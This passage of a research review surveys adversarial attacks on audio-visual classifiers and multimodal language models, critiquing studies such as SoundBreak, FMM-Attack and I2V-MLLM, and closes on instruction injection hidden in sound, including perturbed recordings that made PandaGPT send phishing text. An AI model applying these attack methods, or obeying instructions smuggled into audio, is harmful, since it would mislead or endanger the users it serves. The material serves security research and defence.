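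The disagreement over direction is consistent with the results from the small classifiers, in which two networks trained on the same dataset relied on different modalities. An attacker would have to test each model to find its weaker modality. Piao and colleagues could detect the bias in the models' early layers with a simple linear classifier, so it does not arise only when the models generate their answers. Adjusting that last step, where a developer could most easily correct the bias, removed only part of it.

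## Attacks on timing and on the match between sound and picture

FGSM, PGD and MIM treat a clip as one long list of numbers, so they make no use of two regularities that a single image lacks. The first is that most of a clip's content persists over time. A violin in the first frame is usually still there in the last, and its timbre changes little from one second to the next. The second is that sound and picture agree, so the microphone picks up a violin while the camera shows one. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues designed two attacks, one based on each regularity. Both aim at transfer, so they are judged by how well they fool models whose weights the attacker never used.

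### How much a clip repeats itself

Temporal redundancy is the repetition of the same evidence at many moments. Zhang and colleagues measured it by blanking out random stretches of Kinetics-Sounds clips. Their classifier still got at least half of the clips right with up to about a fifth of the sound and video missing. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) ran the frames of action videos through an image network one at a time and found that neighbouring frames had very similar features. Sound is also redundant. In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) cut recordings into pieces and put them in random order, and models for speech recognition, speaker verification and keyword spotting kept 83.7% of their original accuracy.

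In the blanking experiment, accuracy fell further when the same moments were blanked in both the sound and the video than when different moments were, presumably because each modality can make up for gaps in the other. Blanking the video lowered accuracy by up to 12.3 points more than blanking the sound, so this classifier relied mainly on the picture.

### Why a perturbation made for one model works on another

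The linear violin classifier from the first section shows what transfer depends on. Its score was 0.1, and an attacker who knew the weights could move it by 0.16 with a budget of 0.001. Suppose now that every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, and that the attacker works out the direction of each change on a different model. If a share q of those directions is right for the target, the correct changes lower the score, the others raise it again, and the net shift is

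(2q − 1) × 0.16

Random guessing gets half the directions right, which has no effect. The attacker must get more than 81% right to flip the answer. Doubling the budget to 0.002 lowers the threshold to about 66%, which is one reason attacks that rely on transfer tend to use larger budgets.

In deep networks the directions come from gradients, which can differ a good deal even between related models. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed what happens when a developer trains a public video model further for a new task. The extra training changes the gradients at each layer, so the best perturbation for the public model is no longer the best one for the retrained model.

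In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) ranked the frames of 400 clips by how much each frame mattered to each of six video models. The rankings correlated only weakly between models, so a perturbation that targets the moments one model depends on may miss the moments that matter to another.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer among eight audio-visual classifiers, which they built by combining two visual encoders, two audio encoders and two kinds of fusion (sum and concatenation). They computed FGSM perturbations on one model and tried them on the other seven. The attack succeeded up to 78.3% of the time on the source model and 31.7% of the time, on average, on the others.

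The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the paper defines success as the share of altered clips that the model gets wrong, and a model gets some clips wrong without any attack. The text does not give the eight models' accuracy on clean clips, but Tian and Xu's network misclassified 27.6% of clean clips from the same dataset. If these models had similar error rates and the count included clips they already got wrong, the perturbation added only about four percentage points.

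Masking made the attack transfer better. The attacker makes several copies of the clip, blanks out different moments in each, and combines their gradients. Compared with plain FGSM, this raised the success rate on the seven other models by up to 3.8 points when the attacker masked only the sound, 9.3 points when they masked only the video, and 13.8 points when they masked both. Heavy masking undid the gain by removing too much information.

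Moderate masking helps, probably because cues that recur dominate the combined gradient, and a second model is more likely to use those cues as well. If each moment has a 20% chance of being blank, for example, a pattern that needs five particular moments survives in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the copies. A cue that the model can pick up at any one of five moments survives in 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

Other researchers have used the same idea with different alterations. Wei and colleagues shift the clip forwards and backwards by a few frames, compute a gradient for each version, realign the gradients and take a weighted average. Their attack averaged success rates of 61.56% on Kinetics-400, a large set of action videos, and 48.60% on UCF-101. Deng and colleagues compute gradients on shuffled audio and report gains in transfer of about 23% for speech recognition, 14.7% for speaker verification and 6.3%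 for keyword spotting.

### The two terms and a worked example

The temporal invariance attack adds a penalty to the usual loss. Let fₐ(t) and fᵥ(t) be the sound and picture features that the encoders compute from the perturbed clip at time step t, and let mₐ(t) and mᵥ(t) be the averages of the numbers in those two vectors. The penalty R is the variance of these averages over time:

R = Varₜ[mₐ(t)] + Varₜ[mᵥ(t)]

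R is small when the encoders' outputs for the perturbed clip stay similar from start to finish. An attacker who keeps R small has to spread the attack's effect over the whole clip, which should shift the perturbation towards features that persist over time.

The modality misalignment attack penalises agreement. Its term M is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

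M = (fₐ · fᵥ) / (‖fₐ‖ ‖fᵥ‖)

The paper's text makes clear that Zhang and colleagues mean cosine similarity. The printed formula instead has the norm of the product fₐ · fᵥ in the denominator, so taken literally it would always give 1 or −1.

The combined attack looks for perturbations within the two budgets that

maximise L − λ₁R − λ₂M

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. At each step the attacker also scales, masks, blurs or mixes the input.

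An example clip has three time steps and two features per modality. The picture features are (3, 1) throughout, so their average is always 2 and they add nothing to R. An attacker compares two perturbations of the sound. Perturbation A erases the sound in the middle of the clip, while B changes the sound throughout.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound features at steps 1, 2, 3 | (4, 2), (0, 0), (4, 2) | (1, 3), (1, 2), (1, 4) |
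| Their averages mₐ(t) | 3, 0, 3 | 2, 1.5, 2.5 |
| R | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| Sound features averaged over time | (2.67, 1.33) | (1, 3) |
| M | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Classification loss L (assumed) | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| L − R − M | −0.99 | 0.73 |

For A, the mean of 3, 0 and 3 is 2, and the variance is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. For B, the similarity between (1, 3) and (3, 1) is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. An ordinary attack would select A because its classification loss is higher. With both weights set to 1, the combined attack selects B, which reduces success on the source model somewhat but is intended to increase it on other models.

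### How well the attacks worked

In the main experiment on Kinetics-Sounds, Zhang and colleagues generated perturbations on a single model and tested them on all eight. The combined attack succeeded 95.2% of the time. The temporal invariance attack alone beat PAM, an earlier method that also varies the input during the search, by 15.7 points. The combined attack's result is much firmer evidence of transfer than the preliminary 31.7%, because errors on clean inputs cannot account for a rate that high.

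Momentum helped less than Dong and colleagues had found on images. It improved transfer by 3.6 points for models that concatenate features but often reduced it for models that add them, in one case by 2.3 points from FGSM's 31.5%. Taking more steps without momentum also reduced transfer, as it did on images.

Results on MIT-MUSIC were similar. The best older attack succeeded 85.1% of the time, the modality misalignment attack 93.7%, the temporal invariance attack 95.2% and the combination 97.1%. The test set had about 137 videos, so the ranking of the three new attacks is uncertain.

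In another test, the attackers crafted the perturbation on seven models and tested it on the eighth. All three new attacks succeeded every time. Even FGSM had an average success rate of 79.9% against the models with concatenation, which had seemed more robust in earlier tests. But each of the eight models has the same two types of encoder as another and differs from it only in fusion, so the seven always included a close match for the victim. Zhang and colleagues also found on MIT-MUSIC that perturbations transferred more easily between models with similar structures.

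The encoders, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, date from 2012 to 2015 and are small by present standards. The paper also omits the perturbation budgets and the values of λ₁ and λ₂, so a reader can't tell how noticeable the perturbations were or how much weight each penalty had. In the one test on a newer system, perturbations from the combined attack fooled VideoLLaMA 2 on 74 of 100 clips, compared with 41 for PAM. *SoundBreak* examined transfer between language models instead, and found it to be limited for perturbed sound.

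### Whether persistence explains the transfer

An attack on features that persist throughout a clip may fool models with different structures, because they can all learn to use those features. A violin's shape is visible throughout, for example, whereas a particular movement of the bow may matter to only one model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that image perturbations computed on several public CLIP models also fooled commercial systems. It suggests a related explanation, that the perturbations act on concepts the models share rather than on anything specific to one model.

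But attacks with the opposite aim also transfer well. Kim and colleagues made neighbouring frames look as different as possible to the source model. They computed a universal perturbation from still photographs and an image network, then added it to videos that had not been used to compute it. It succeeded 79.31% of the time on six video models trained on Kinetics-400, compared with 65.90% for an earlier method they had adapted to the same setting. On UCF-101, where the models misclassified fewer than 10% of clean clips, the rates were 51.96% and 30.48%. Part of the gain may have come from random noise that the attack adds during the search, but using the same amount of computation to add more noise helped less than making the frames dissimilar. Lu and colleagues also include a term that disrupts coherence between frames.

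Zhang and colleagues' account is somewhat confused. They say in their introduction that the temporal attack introduces inconsistencies between frames, but their formula penalises them. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because R depends only on the average of each feature vector. If the features are (4, 0) at one step and (0, 4) at the next, the average is 2 both times and R is zero, yet the vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is also zero. A single perturbation could therefore satisfy both R and the term used by Kim and colleagues. R cannot measure whether the perturbation concentrates on lasting features.

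*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) found that attacks on speech recognisers transferred better when they targeted low-level acoustic features than when they targeted higher-level features closer to meaning. This is compatible with an explanation based on persistence, because timbre is a low-level property that can last for a whole clip, but it fits poorly with one based on shared concepts.

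*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that perturbations hidden below the threshold of hearing failed to transfer between speech-denoising networks of different designs, and even between three versions of the same design. When the attackers trained perturbations on two versions and tested them on the third, the speech got worse but stayed intelligible. The result may not carry over to classifiers, because these networks produce sound rather than a category, but it does show that redundancy in the input does not guarantee transfer.

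### Whether misalignment causes the transfer

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that making sound and picture features less similar helps an attack transfer. Their first evidence comes from four attacks: FGSM, FGSM in small steps, MIM, and a variant of MIM that looks ahead before each step. Those that transferred better also left the features less similar.

The pattern across these four attacks could easily have another cause. An attack that moves the features further from their original values will tend to cause more errors and, as a side effect, move the audio and visual features further apart. The order of the four attacks is also not stable, because extra steps and momentum sometimes reduced transfer elsewhere in the same paper.

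The modality misalignment attack is a better test because it deliberately lowers the similarity. It reached 93.7% on MIT-MUSIC, against 85.1% for the best older attack, which supports the hypothesis. This result doesn't settle whether the attack works by breaking the match or simply by pushing the features further. Testing an attack that moved each modality's features away from their clean values, without regard to the other modality, would help distinguish between these explanations.

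There is also reason to doubt that M measures a match at all in models that concatenate features. In the worked example, B gives average sound features of (1, 3) and a similarity of 0.6 with the picture. Swapping the two sound features, along with their weights in the last layer, leaves every score unchanged, but the sound vector becomes (3, 1) and the similarity rises to 1. Nothing in ordinary classification training ties the first sound feature to the first picture feature, so the starting value of M depends partly on the arbitrary order of the features. In models that add the two vectors, the sound features can't be reordered on their own without changing the scores, because both modalities share one set of weights.

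Tian and Xu changed the similarity between sound and picture features during training. On AVE, accuracy averaged over FGSM attacks on the sound, the picture and both was 24.71% for an ordinary model, 25.95% for one trained to make the features more similar, and 34.66% for one trained to make them less similar. Low similarity therefore does not in itself make a model fragile. The attackers had full access to the model, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to other models. Lowering the similarity may still help a perturbation transfer, but it may also create the kind of mismatch that some defences are designed to detect.

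## Perturbed sound and video against multimodal language models

Tian and Xu's classifier turns fused features into a score in a single step, but an audio-visual language model has dozens of layers between its encoders and its answer. An attacker who has the weights can therefore choose which part of the model to target. *SoundBreak* compares six such targets. Each attack changes only the sound, and any wrong answer counts as a success. The preprint covers three models, VideoLLaMA 2, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. The paper in the July 2026 proceedings of ACL, a conference on language technology, covers four and adds simulated room acoustics.

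### Six targets inside one model

The attacker computes a single ten-second perturbation δ and adds it to every clip, repeating it when the clip is longer. This makes it a universal perturbation. With q for the question, the search is

minimise the average of J(xₐ + δ, xᵥ, q) over the training clips

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and the six attacks differ only in J. After each gradient step the attacker clips δ back to the budget, as in PGD. One run takes 20 to 25 hours on a graphics processor.

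The encoder objective acts at the earliest stage. Here J is the average cosine similarity between the audio tokens of the clean clip and those of the perturbed one, so minimising it turns each token away from its original direction. The attacker needs only the model's audio branch, without any questions, answers or video.

Three objectives target attention, the mechanism through which each token in a layer of the language model draws information from other tokens. The first reduces the total attention to video tokens, the second increases the total attention to audio tokens, and the third pushes the whole attention pattern towards random numbers. The hidden-state objective makes the vectors that each layer passes to the next less similar to those for the clean clip. The output objective lowers the probability of the correct answer. A combined attack adds all six objectives with equal weight.

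### Results on VideoLLaMA 2

The researchers trained each perturbation on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. They tested it on other AVQA clips, on Music-AVQA (short answers about musical performances) and on AVSD (free-form descriptions of home videos). The success rate is the share of the model's originally correct answers that become wrong once the perturbation is added. The last column gives the SI-SNR, where lower values mean a louder perturbation.

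| Objective | AVQA (%) | Music-AVQA (%) | AVSD (%) | SI-SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | −1.77 |
| More attention to audio | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 0.33 |
| Less attention to video | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | −1.02 |
| Random attention | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 0.05 |
| Hidden states | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 0.56 |
| Output | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | −11.48 |
| All combined | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | −6.23 |

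The combined attack reduced accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%, which is worse than guessing among a handful of options. The perturbation therefore steers the model away from right answers, or perhaps towards replies that match none of the options, in addition to depriving it of usable sound.

*SoundBreak* concludes that the audio encoder is the critical weak point because the encoder objective had a success rate of 89.12%, compared with 10.27% for the output objective. Another table in the preprint undermines this comparison. The 10.27% comes from 300,000 steps on 2,000 clips, but the same output objective reached 64.07% after 200,000 steps on 1,000 clips, 78.82% after 200,000 steps on 10,000 clips, and 93.15% after 500,000 steps on 10,000 clips. The last figure is higher than the encoder objective's, and the 10.27% looks like one bad run. *SoundBreak* notes that success rates depend on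 the random starting conditions, but gives only one figure for each setting.

The encoder attack's success rate also varies. When the researchers ran the attack until it stopped improving, it succeeded 49.2% of the time with a budget of 0.3, 51.89% with 0.7 and 73.51% with 1.0, all well below the figure in the main table. The ranking of the objectives is therefore unreliable, although an attacker can break this model by targeting either its encoder or its output.

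Some of the weaker results also conflict with the preprint's own accuracy figures. On clean clips, the model answered 1,912 of 2,000 AVQA questions correctly (95.6%). If reducing attention to video had flipped 18.72% of those answers, 1,554 would still be correct. Even if all 88 wrong answers had become right, accuracy could not exceed 82.1%, yet the preprint reports 92.0%. The figures for random attention are also inconsistent. For the encoder objective and the combined attack, the share of flipped answers roughly matches the reported accuracy.

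### Which layers matter

The researchers also restricted some attacks to part of VideoLLaMA 2's 28 layers.

| Success on AVQA (%) | More attention to audio | Less attention to video | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–10 | 39.75 | 2.25 | 32.85 |
| Layers 11–18 | 11.98 | 27.92 | 2.90 |
| Layers 19–28 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.62 |
| All layers | 56.21 | 18.72 | 15.13 |

Attacks aimed at the last ten layers hardly worked. The early layers mattered most for attacks on audio attention and hidden states, and the middle layers for attacks on video attention. Attacking all layers substantially increased success only for audio attention, although *SoundBreak* presents the increase as general. For hidden states and video attention, attacking every layer worked less well than attacking only the most effective group, perhaps because including the other layers misdirected the search.

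The combined attack more than tripled the average attention to audio tokens, from 9.01 to 29.23, while attention to video tokens fell only from 15.50 to 13.30. The model still attended to the clean video but answered incorrectly.

The model's wrong answers also came with nearly the usual confidence, which the preprint measures as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. For successful combined attacks on AVQA, confidence averaged 0.85, compared with 0.93 on the clean clips. A monitor that flags uncertain answers would probably miss many of these. Other attacks lowered confidence more, and the one that increased attention to audio reduced it from 0.935 to 0.712. On AVSD the difference was never more than 0.01, but confidence on clean clips was only about 0.65.

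### Whether the distortion is low

The perturbations in *SoundBreak* are large relative to the original sound, although the paper describes its strongest attacks as causing little perceptual distortion. The encoder objective's SI-SNR of −1.77 dB means that the perturbation has 10^0.177, or about 1.5, times the power of the original sound. The factor is 4.2 for the combined attack and 14 for the output objective. Even the quietest perturbation in the table has 88% of the power of the original sound.

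An audio sample in these experiments lies between −1 and 1, so the smallest perturbation budget, 0.3, lets the attacker change every sample by up to 30% of the maximum amplitude. A budget of 1.0 allows a perturbation as loud as the loudest sound the file can hold. By comparison, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations reached at most about 3% of the recording's peak amplitude.

The claim of low distortion rests mainly on LPIPS, a measure for comparing images, which the researchers applied to spectrograms. The encoder attack scored 0.08, where 0 means identical. This may show that the spectrograms look alike to an image network, but the researchers didn't test whether listeners could hear a difference. The abstract also mentions the 96% success rate close to a claim that attacks can succeed with an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and a positive SI-SNR. The attack with the 96% rate meets neither limit, with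 an LPIPS of 0.14 and an SI-SNR of −6.23 dB. The most successful attack that meets both limits increases attention to audio and succeeds 56.21% of the time.

### What noise alone would have done

Perturbations this loud might do some of their damage by drowning out the soundtrack. The attacks also start from a recording of ringing bells, so a model might answer "bells" because the bells are still audible. Adding random noise of equal loudness would have tested the first possibility, and adding the unaltered bells would have tested the second, but the preprint reports neither control.

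Some of the paper's other results can serve as a loudness control on AVQA. Perturbations trained on Music-AVQA with the encoder objective succeeded on 89.07% of Music-AVQA questions but only 2.30% of AVQA questions. If they were about as loud as the perturbations trained on AVQA, loudness accounts for very little of the 89.12% success rate that an AVQA-trained perturbation achieves. In two short training runs with the output objective, which also began with the bells, the success rate stayed near 2%.

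The music-trained perturbations that barely affected AVQA flipped between 21.93% and 30.88% of the AVSD descriptions, and the AVQA-trained attacks all flipped at least 41%. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged whether each description was correct. Even a harmless change to the soundtrack could lead VideoLLaMA 2 to word a description slightly differently, and the judge might then reject it. If such rewordings of a description passed 70% of the time, a harmless change would turn a pass into a fail in 30% of cases, and each would count as a successful attack. Without a control, it is impossible to tell how much of the 41% to 59% comes from such rewording. The combined attack's lead over the hidden-state attack, 59.48% against 41.53%, is better evidence that optimisation had some effect.

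A single "universal" perturbation works on thousands of clips it was not trained on, as long as they resemble the training clips. Perturbations trained on AVQA flipped at most 13.80% of answers about music.

### Whether perturbed sound transfers

Zhang and colleagues' perturbations transferred easily between small classifiers. *SoundBreak* finds little transfer between language models, but its main test was poor because it used the output objective, which failed about nine times out of ten even on the models the perturbations were made for.

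| Success rate (%) | Tested on VideoLLaMA 2 | Tested on Qwen 2.5 Omni | Tested on Qwen 3 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made on VideoLLaMA 2 | 10.27 | 4.61 | 3.62 |
| Made on Qwen 2.5 Omni | 1.97 | 5.10 | 1.12 |
| Made on Qwen 3 Omni | 1.80 | 3.80 | 4.40 |

None of these perturbations could have scored high on a model other than the one it was made on, but some transferred considerably in relative terms. The one made on Qwen 3 Omni did 86% as well on Qwen 2.5 Omni as on Qwen 3 Omni itself. The longer runs that reached 93.15% on VideoLLaMA 2 would have been a much better test of transfer.

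A second comparison measured how far the encoder objective moves the features of different audio encoders. Again, most of the attacks were weak even against the encoders they targeted. Cosine similarity to the clean features fell to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA 2's encoder, but only to 0.74 on Qwen 2.5 Omni's and 0.93 on Qwen 3 Omni's. The perturbation made for VideoLLaMA 2 reduced the similarity to 0.62 on PANNs, a separate sound-tagging network, which is a larger shift than the attack on Qwen 2.5 Omni produced in its own target.

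The same encoder perturbation also severely impaired Whisper, a speech recogniser that wasn't used to make it. It succeeded on 97.38% of recordings and increased the word error rate by 0.959, or nearly one extra error per word. The figures in *SoundBreak* don't support its explanation that this was due to the size of the distortion. The combined perturbation had almost three times the power of the encoder one but increased the error rate by only 0.491. The perturbation that reduced attention to video was nearly as loud as the encoder one but increased the error rate by 0.100. Something in the encoder perturbation besides its loudness seems to affect Whisper. Both Qwen models use Whisper-style audio encoders, so it would have been the obvious perturbation to try on them.

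All of the preprint's tests add the perturbation to a file, starting at the first sample. An attacker using a loudspeaker in a room can't know when a recording begins, and the walls add echoes. The later version of *SoundBreak* simulates the echoes with room impulse responses, which describe how a room alters a single sharp sound, and reports that the perturbations remain effective. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, argue that researchers have abstracted away key acoustic factors because digital attacks are hard to scale up to the physical world. The simulation makes an attack through the air more plausible, but it doesn't replace a test with a real loudspeaker and microphone.

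### Which frames the model sees

Video poses a difficulty that sound does not, because the model processes only a small fraction of the frames. If a model samples eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second clip of 300, the sampled frames are 1.25 seconds apart and the model never receives the other 292. In a ten-minute video, the eight frames are 75 seconds apart.

Sampling only some of a video's frames is a weakness even when nobody computes a perturbation. A one-second scene at a random position in the ten-second clip has a 20% chance of falling between two sampled frames. In the ten-minute video the chance is almost 99%. The model still describes the video fluently without having seen the scene, which matters if it is used to find material that breaks a platform's rules. Sampling more frames narrows the gaps but requires more computation.

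Resizing loses further detail. VideoLLaMA 2 uses frames 336 pixels wide, so an object 100 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame shrinks to about 17 pixels. Changing the language model cannot recover the detail that sampling and resizing have removed.

Sparse sampling is an obstacle for an attacker who does compute a perturbation. If the attacker alters 30% of the frames without knowing which eight the model will sample, an average of 2.4 sampled frames will carry the perturbation. The chance that all eight do is 0.3⁸, or less than one in 10,000, and the chance that none does is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The attacker can try to guess which frames the model will sample, or can perturb every frame.

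### Choosing frames by motion

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FMM-Attack*, took the first approach against Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, two language models that take in video. They measured the motion in each frame and perturbed those with the most, on the view that such frames differ from their neighbours and carry more of the answer. Their search has three terms:

minimise λ₁ Σₜ‖δₜ‖₂ − λ₂Dᵥ − λ₃Dₕ

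Here δₜ is the change to frame t. Dᵥ is the mean squared difference between the clean and perturbed video features, and Dₕ is the same for the hidden state just before the language model's output. The first term adds up the sizes of the changes across frames, which favours changing few frames. Changes of size 3 and 4 in two frames have the same total energy as a change of size 5 in one frame, because 3² + 4² = 5², but their sizes add up to 7 instead of 5.

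The attack ran for 1,000 PGD steps and could change each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Li and colleagues also ran controls of a kind that *SoundBreak* lacks, testing random noise with the same average size as the perturbation and replacing the whole video with black or white frames. The table gives the share of Video-ChatGPT's answers that two judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accepted when the attack covered every frame.

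| Accepted answers (%) | ActivityNet, GPT-3.5 | ActivityNet, GPT-4 | MSVD-QA, GPT-3.5 | MSVD-QA, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video | 50 | 33 | 62 | 60 |
| Random noise | 45 | 33 | 58 | 60 |
| Black frames | 30 | 17 | 46 | 40 |
| White frames | 31 | 19 | 48 | 44 |
| FMM-Attack | 20 | 13 | 36 | 34 |

Random noise did little, so the damage comes from the computed pattern. The model could still answer many of the questions when shown only black frames. It did worse under attack, which means that the perturbed video misled it rather than merely hiding the evidence, but the difference is only 4 to 10 points. All the MSVD-QA percentages are even numbers, which would fit a test set of 50 questions. If that is the size, GPT-4's 40% and 34% are three questions apart. The two judges' scores for the same clean answers on ActivityNet also differed by 17 points, so the choice of language-model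 judge can change a result considerably.

Choosing frames by motion rather than at random made hardly any difference. With a fifth of the frames perturbed, GPT-3.5 gave the answers an average of 2.75 out of 5 when frames were chosen by motion and 2.78 when they were chosen at random, compared with 3.20 for clean video. Perturbing every frame reduced the score to 1.64. The attack therefore loses most of its strength when limited to a fifth of the frames, although Li and colleagues emphasise that it can work on less than 20% of them.

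Perturbing the language model's hidden state alone did more damage than perturbing the video features alone, and perturbing both did the most. *SoundBreak* found the opposite ranking, with attacks on the encoder doing the most damage. The two studies attacked different models through different inputs and used different distance measures, so neither result shows where language models in general are weakest. Some perturbed videos also made Video-ChatGPT produce strings of repeated characters instead of sentences. Attacks on the video features caused this more often, and none of the three controls did. Such output is a drawback for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed because it is obviously wrong.

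### Attacks made on image models

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, perturbed every frame of a video without access to the model under attack. Their method, I2V-MLLM, develops the attack on a stand-in model that answers questions about still images. This can work because many video models encode each frame as a separate image.

The attacker first cuts the video into short pieces, each about three frames long, and perturbs the first frame of each piece with 50 steps of PGD. The search lowers three similarities in the stand-in model:

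1. between the clean and perturbed features from the image encoder, averaged both over time and over the area of the frame
2. between the clean and perturbed features after the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model
3. between the perturbed image features and the features of a caption that states the right answer, such as "The man is eating"

The attacker then copies each perturbation onto every frame in its piece of the video, so any frame the target samples is perturbed. This copying raised the average success rate on MSVD-QA from 32.65% to 57.98%.

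Two more elaborate ways of spreading the perturbation did worse. Shifting it to follow the motion in the video gave 42.69%, and blending gradually from one perturbation to the next gave 52.55%. Blending weakens the perturbation because, halfway between two perturbed frames, a pixel that one perturbation raises by 16 levels and the other lowers by 16 does not change. If the two perturbations agree on half the pixels, half of the perturbation disappears at that midpoint.

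The next table shows each target's accuracy on MSVD-QA, with the reported success rate in brackets. Huang and colleagues made the FMM perturbations on Video-LLaMA, so the last entry in the Video-LLaMA column is a white-box result. I2V is an older attack that uses the image encoder CLIP as a stand-in for the target, while I2V-MLLM uses BLIP-2, a model for images and text.

| Target | Clean | FMM-Attack | I2V | I2V-MLLM |
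|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.89 | 61.53 (8.70) | 51.53 (32.17) | 34.72 (48.39) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 48.95 | 49.40 (18.76) | 43.63 (33.39) | 29.33 (45.54) |
| VideoChat | 60.24 | 60.20 (13.84) | 49.57 (41.13) | 26.08 (63.09) |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.81 | 48.39 (27.93) | 46.49 (36.51) | 17.07 (74.91) |

The FMM column shows that success rates can mislead, because they count only changes from right to wrong. On VideoChat, the attack succeeded on 13.84% of the questions that the model had answered correctly, yet accuracy changed by only 0.04 points, so about as many wrong answers must have become right. The effect is larger on MSRVTT-QA, where FMM perturbations made on Chat-UniVi had a success rate of 32.50% on Video-LLaMA even though that model's accuracy rose from 31.42% to 32.03%. By this measure, an attack will appear to succeed on any model whose answers vary, whatever the reason.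 The same problem makes the AVSD results for perturbed sound hard to interpret, and competing definitions of success make it hard to compare studies.

I2V-MLLM passes the stricter test, lowering average accuracy over the four targets from 56.0% to 26.8%, whereas I2V lowered it to 47.8%. Its success rate on Video-LLaMA exceeded the 64.14% of a white-box attack that perturbed every frame the model sampled, but the white-box attack did better on the other three targets.

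The comparison with FMM-Attack is less fair than it looks. Huang and colleagues limited FMM-Attack to 30% of the frames and gave every method 50 steps, while Li and colleagues had used 1,000. Copying its perturbations across the whole video raised its average success rate only from 17.31% to 20.60%, so missed frames were not its main problem. Perturbations made on one video model apparently fit that model too closely.

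Shared components may explain part of I2V-MLLM's success. VideoChat and BLIP-2 both connect their visual encoder to the language model with a Q-Former, a projector that also aligns visual features with text. When the stand-in was LLaVA, an image model with a simpler projector, the average success rate fell from 57.98% to 47.92%, still well above I2V's 35.80%.

The attacker wrote the captions from the test questions and their correct answers, but someone who uploads a video will not usually know what others will ask about it. LLaVA's 47.92% is a better guide to that situation because that version of the attack did not use the captions. All four targets used a language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, and none of the tests included a commercial system.

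### Perturbing several inputs together

The two video attacks and the perturbed-sound attacks alter either the picture or the soundtrack, but not both. Mustakim and colleagues altered several inputs together in a 2025 study of how models judge whether short videos are appropriate. *SoundBreak* classes their attack as targeted, meaning that it is designed to produce a particular wrong verdict, and argues that coordinated changes to several inputs are technically difficult and easy to detect. Coordinating the changes is easier on a short-video platform, where the uploader controls every input, including on-screen text.

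Coordinated attacks can also take little computation. Chen and Ghadiyaram made the model give a chosen answer by using matching speech and on-screen text, which required no gradients. A perturbation can go further by carrying an instruction.

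## Instructions hidden in sound

In an instruction injection attack, a model follows instructions contained in material it should only process. For example, something in a podcast could make an assistant email the user's calendar to a stranger. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) calls this injection indirect because the attacker never talks to the model. The user supplies the recording without knowing what it contains, so the attack can reach even a chatbot with no internet connection.

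### One channel for the user and the room

A program that handles text can send the user's message and a document to the model in separate fields, although models still sometimes obey instructions in the document. A microphone records only the sum of the sounds that reach it. If the user's voice contributes 0.20 to the waveform at some instant and a television contributes 0.05, the recording contains 0.25, with no mark of where either part came from. The model has to work out from the sound itself which words to obey. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the user's voice as the only trustworthy part of the audio an assistant receives. The paper also points out that a microphone picks up its surroundings all the time, whereas a user normally has to choose to share a text or a picture.

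Injection is harder than causing an error. In *SoundBreak*, any wrong answer counted as a success, but an injected command has to come out as one particular text. A language model writes text one token at a time, so the probability of the whole command is a product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each token of a 20-token command has a probability of 0.95, the whole command appears only 36% of the time, compared with 82% at 0.99 per token. The attacker often also wants the model to keep giving sensible answers about the recording, so that the user suspects nothing.

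### From voice commands to conversations

Early attacks on speech recognisers mostly tried to increase the number of wrong words, according to Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. By 2018 several groups, including Carlini and Wagner, could make a recogniser transcribe a sentence of their choice, such as a command to open a malicious website. DolphinAttack exploited the microphone instead, carrying commands on ultrasound, which people cannot hear. A recogniser only produces a transcript, so the harm depended on what another program did with it.

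Each reply from a chatbot becomes part of the conversation it reads before writing the next one, so an attack that changes one reply can also affect later ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated attacks on PandaGPT, a language model that accepts sound, using perturbed recordings. One recording made it reply with a phishing message. Another made its first reply include an instruction to mention Italy, which PandaGPT followed in later replies. Adding a spoken command to the recording instead did not work. The researchers reported no success rates and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. The user could also read the injected instruction in the first reply.

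### AudioHijack

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. Their attack, AudioHijack, changes only the recording that the user asks about. The attacker needs the model's weights but cannot see or alter the user's request. The recording could be a video from the web, the attacker's own voice in an online meeting, or a file that an automated assistant fetches by itself.

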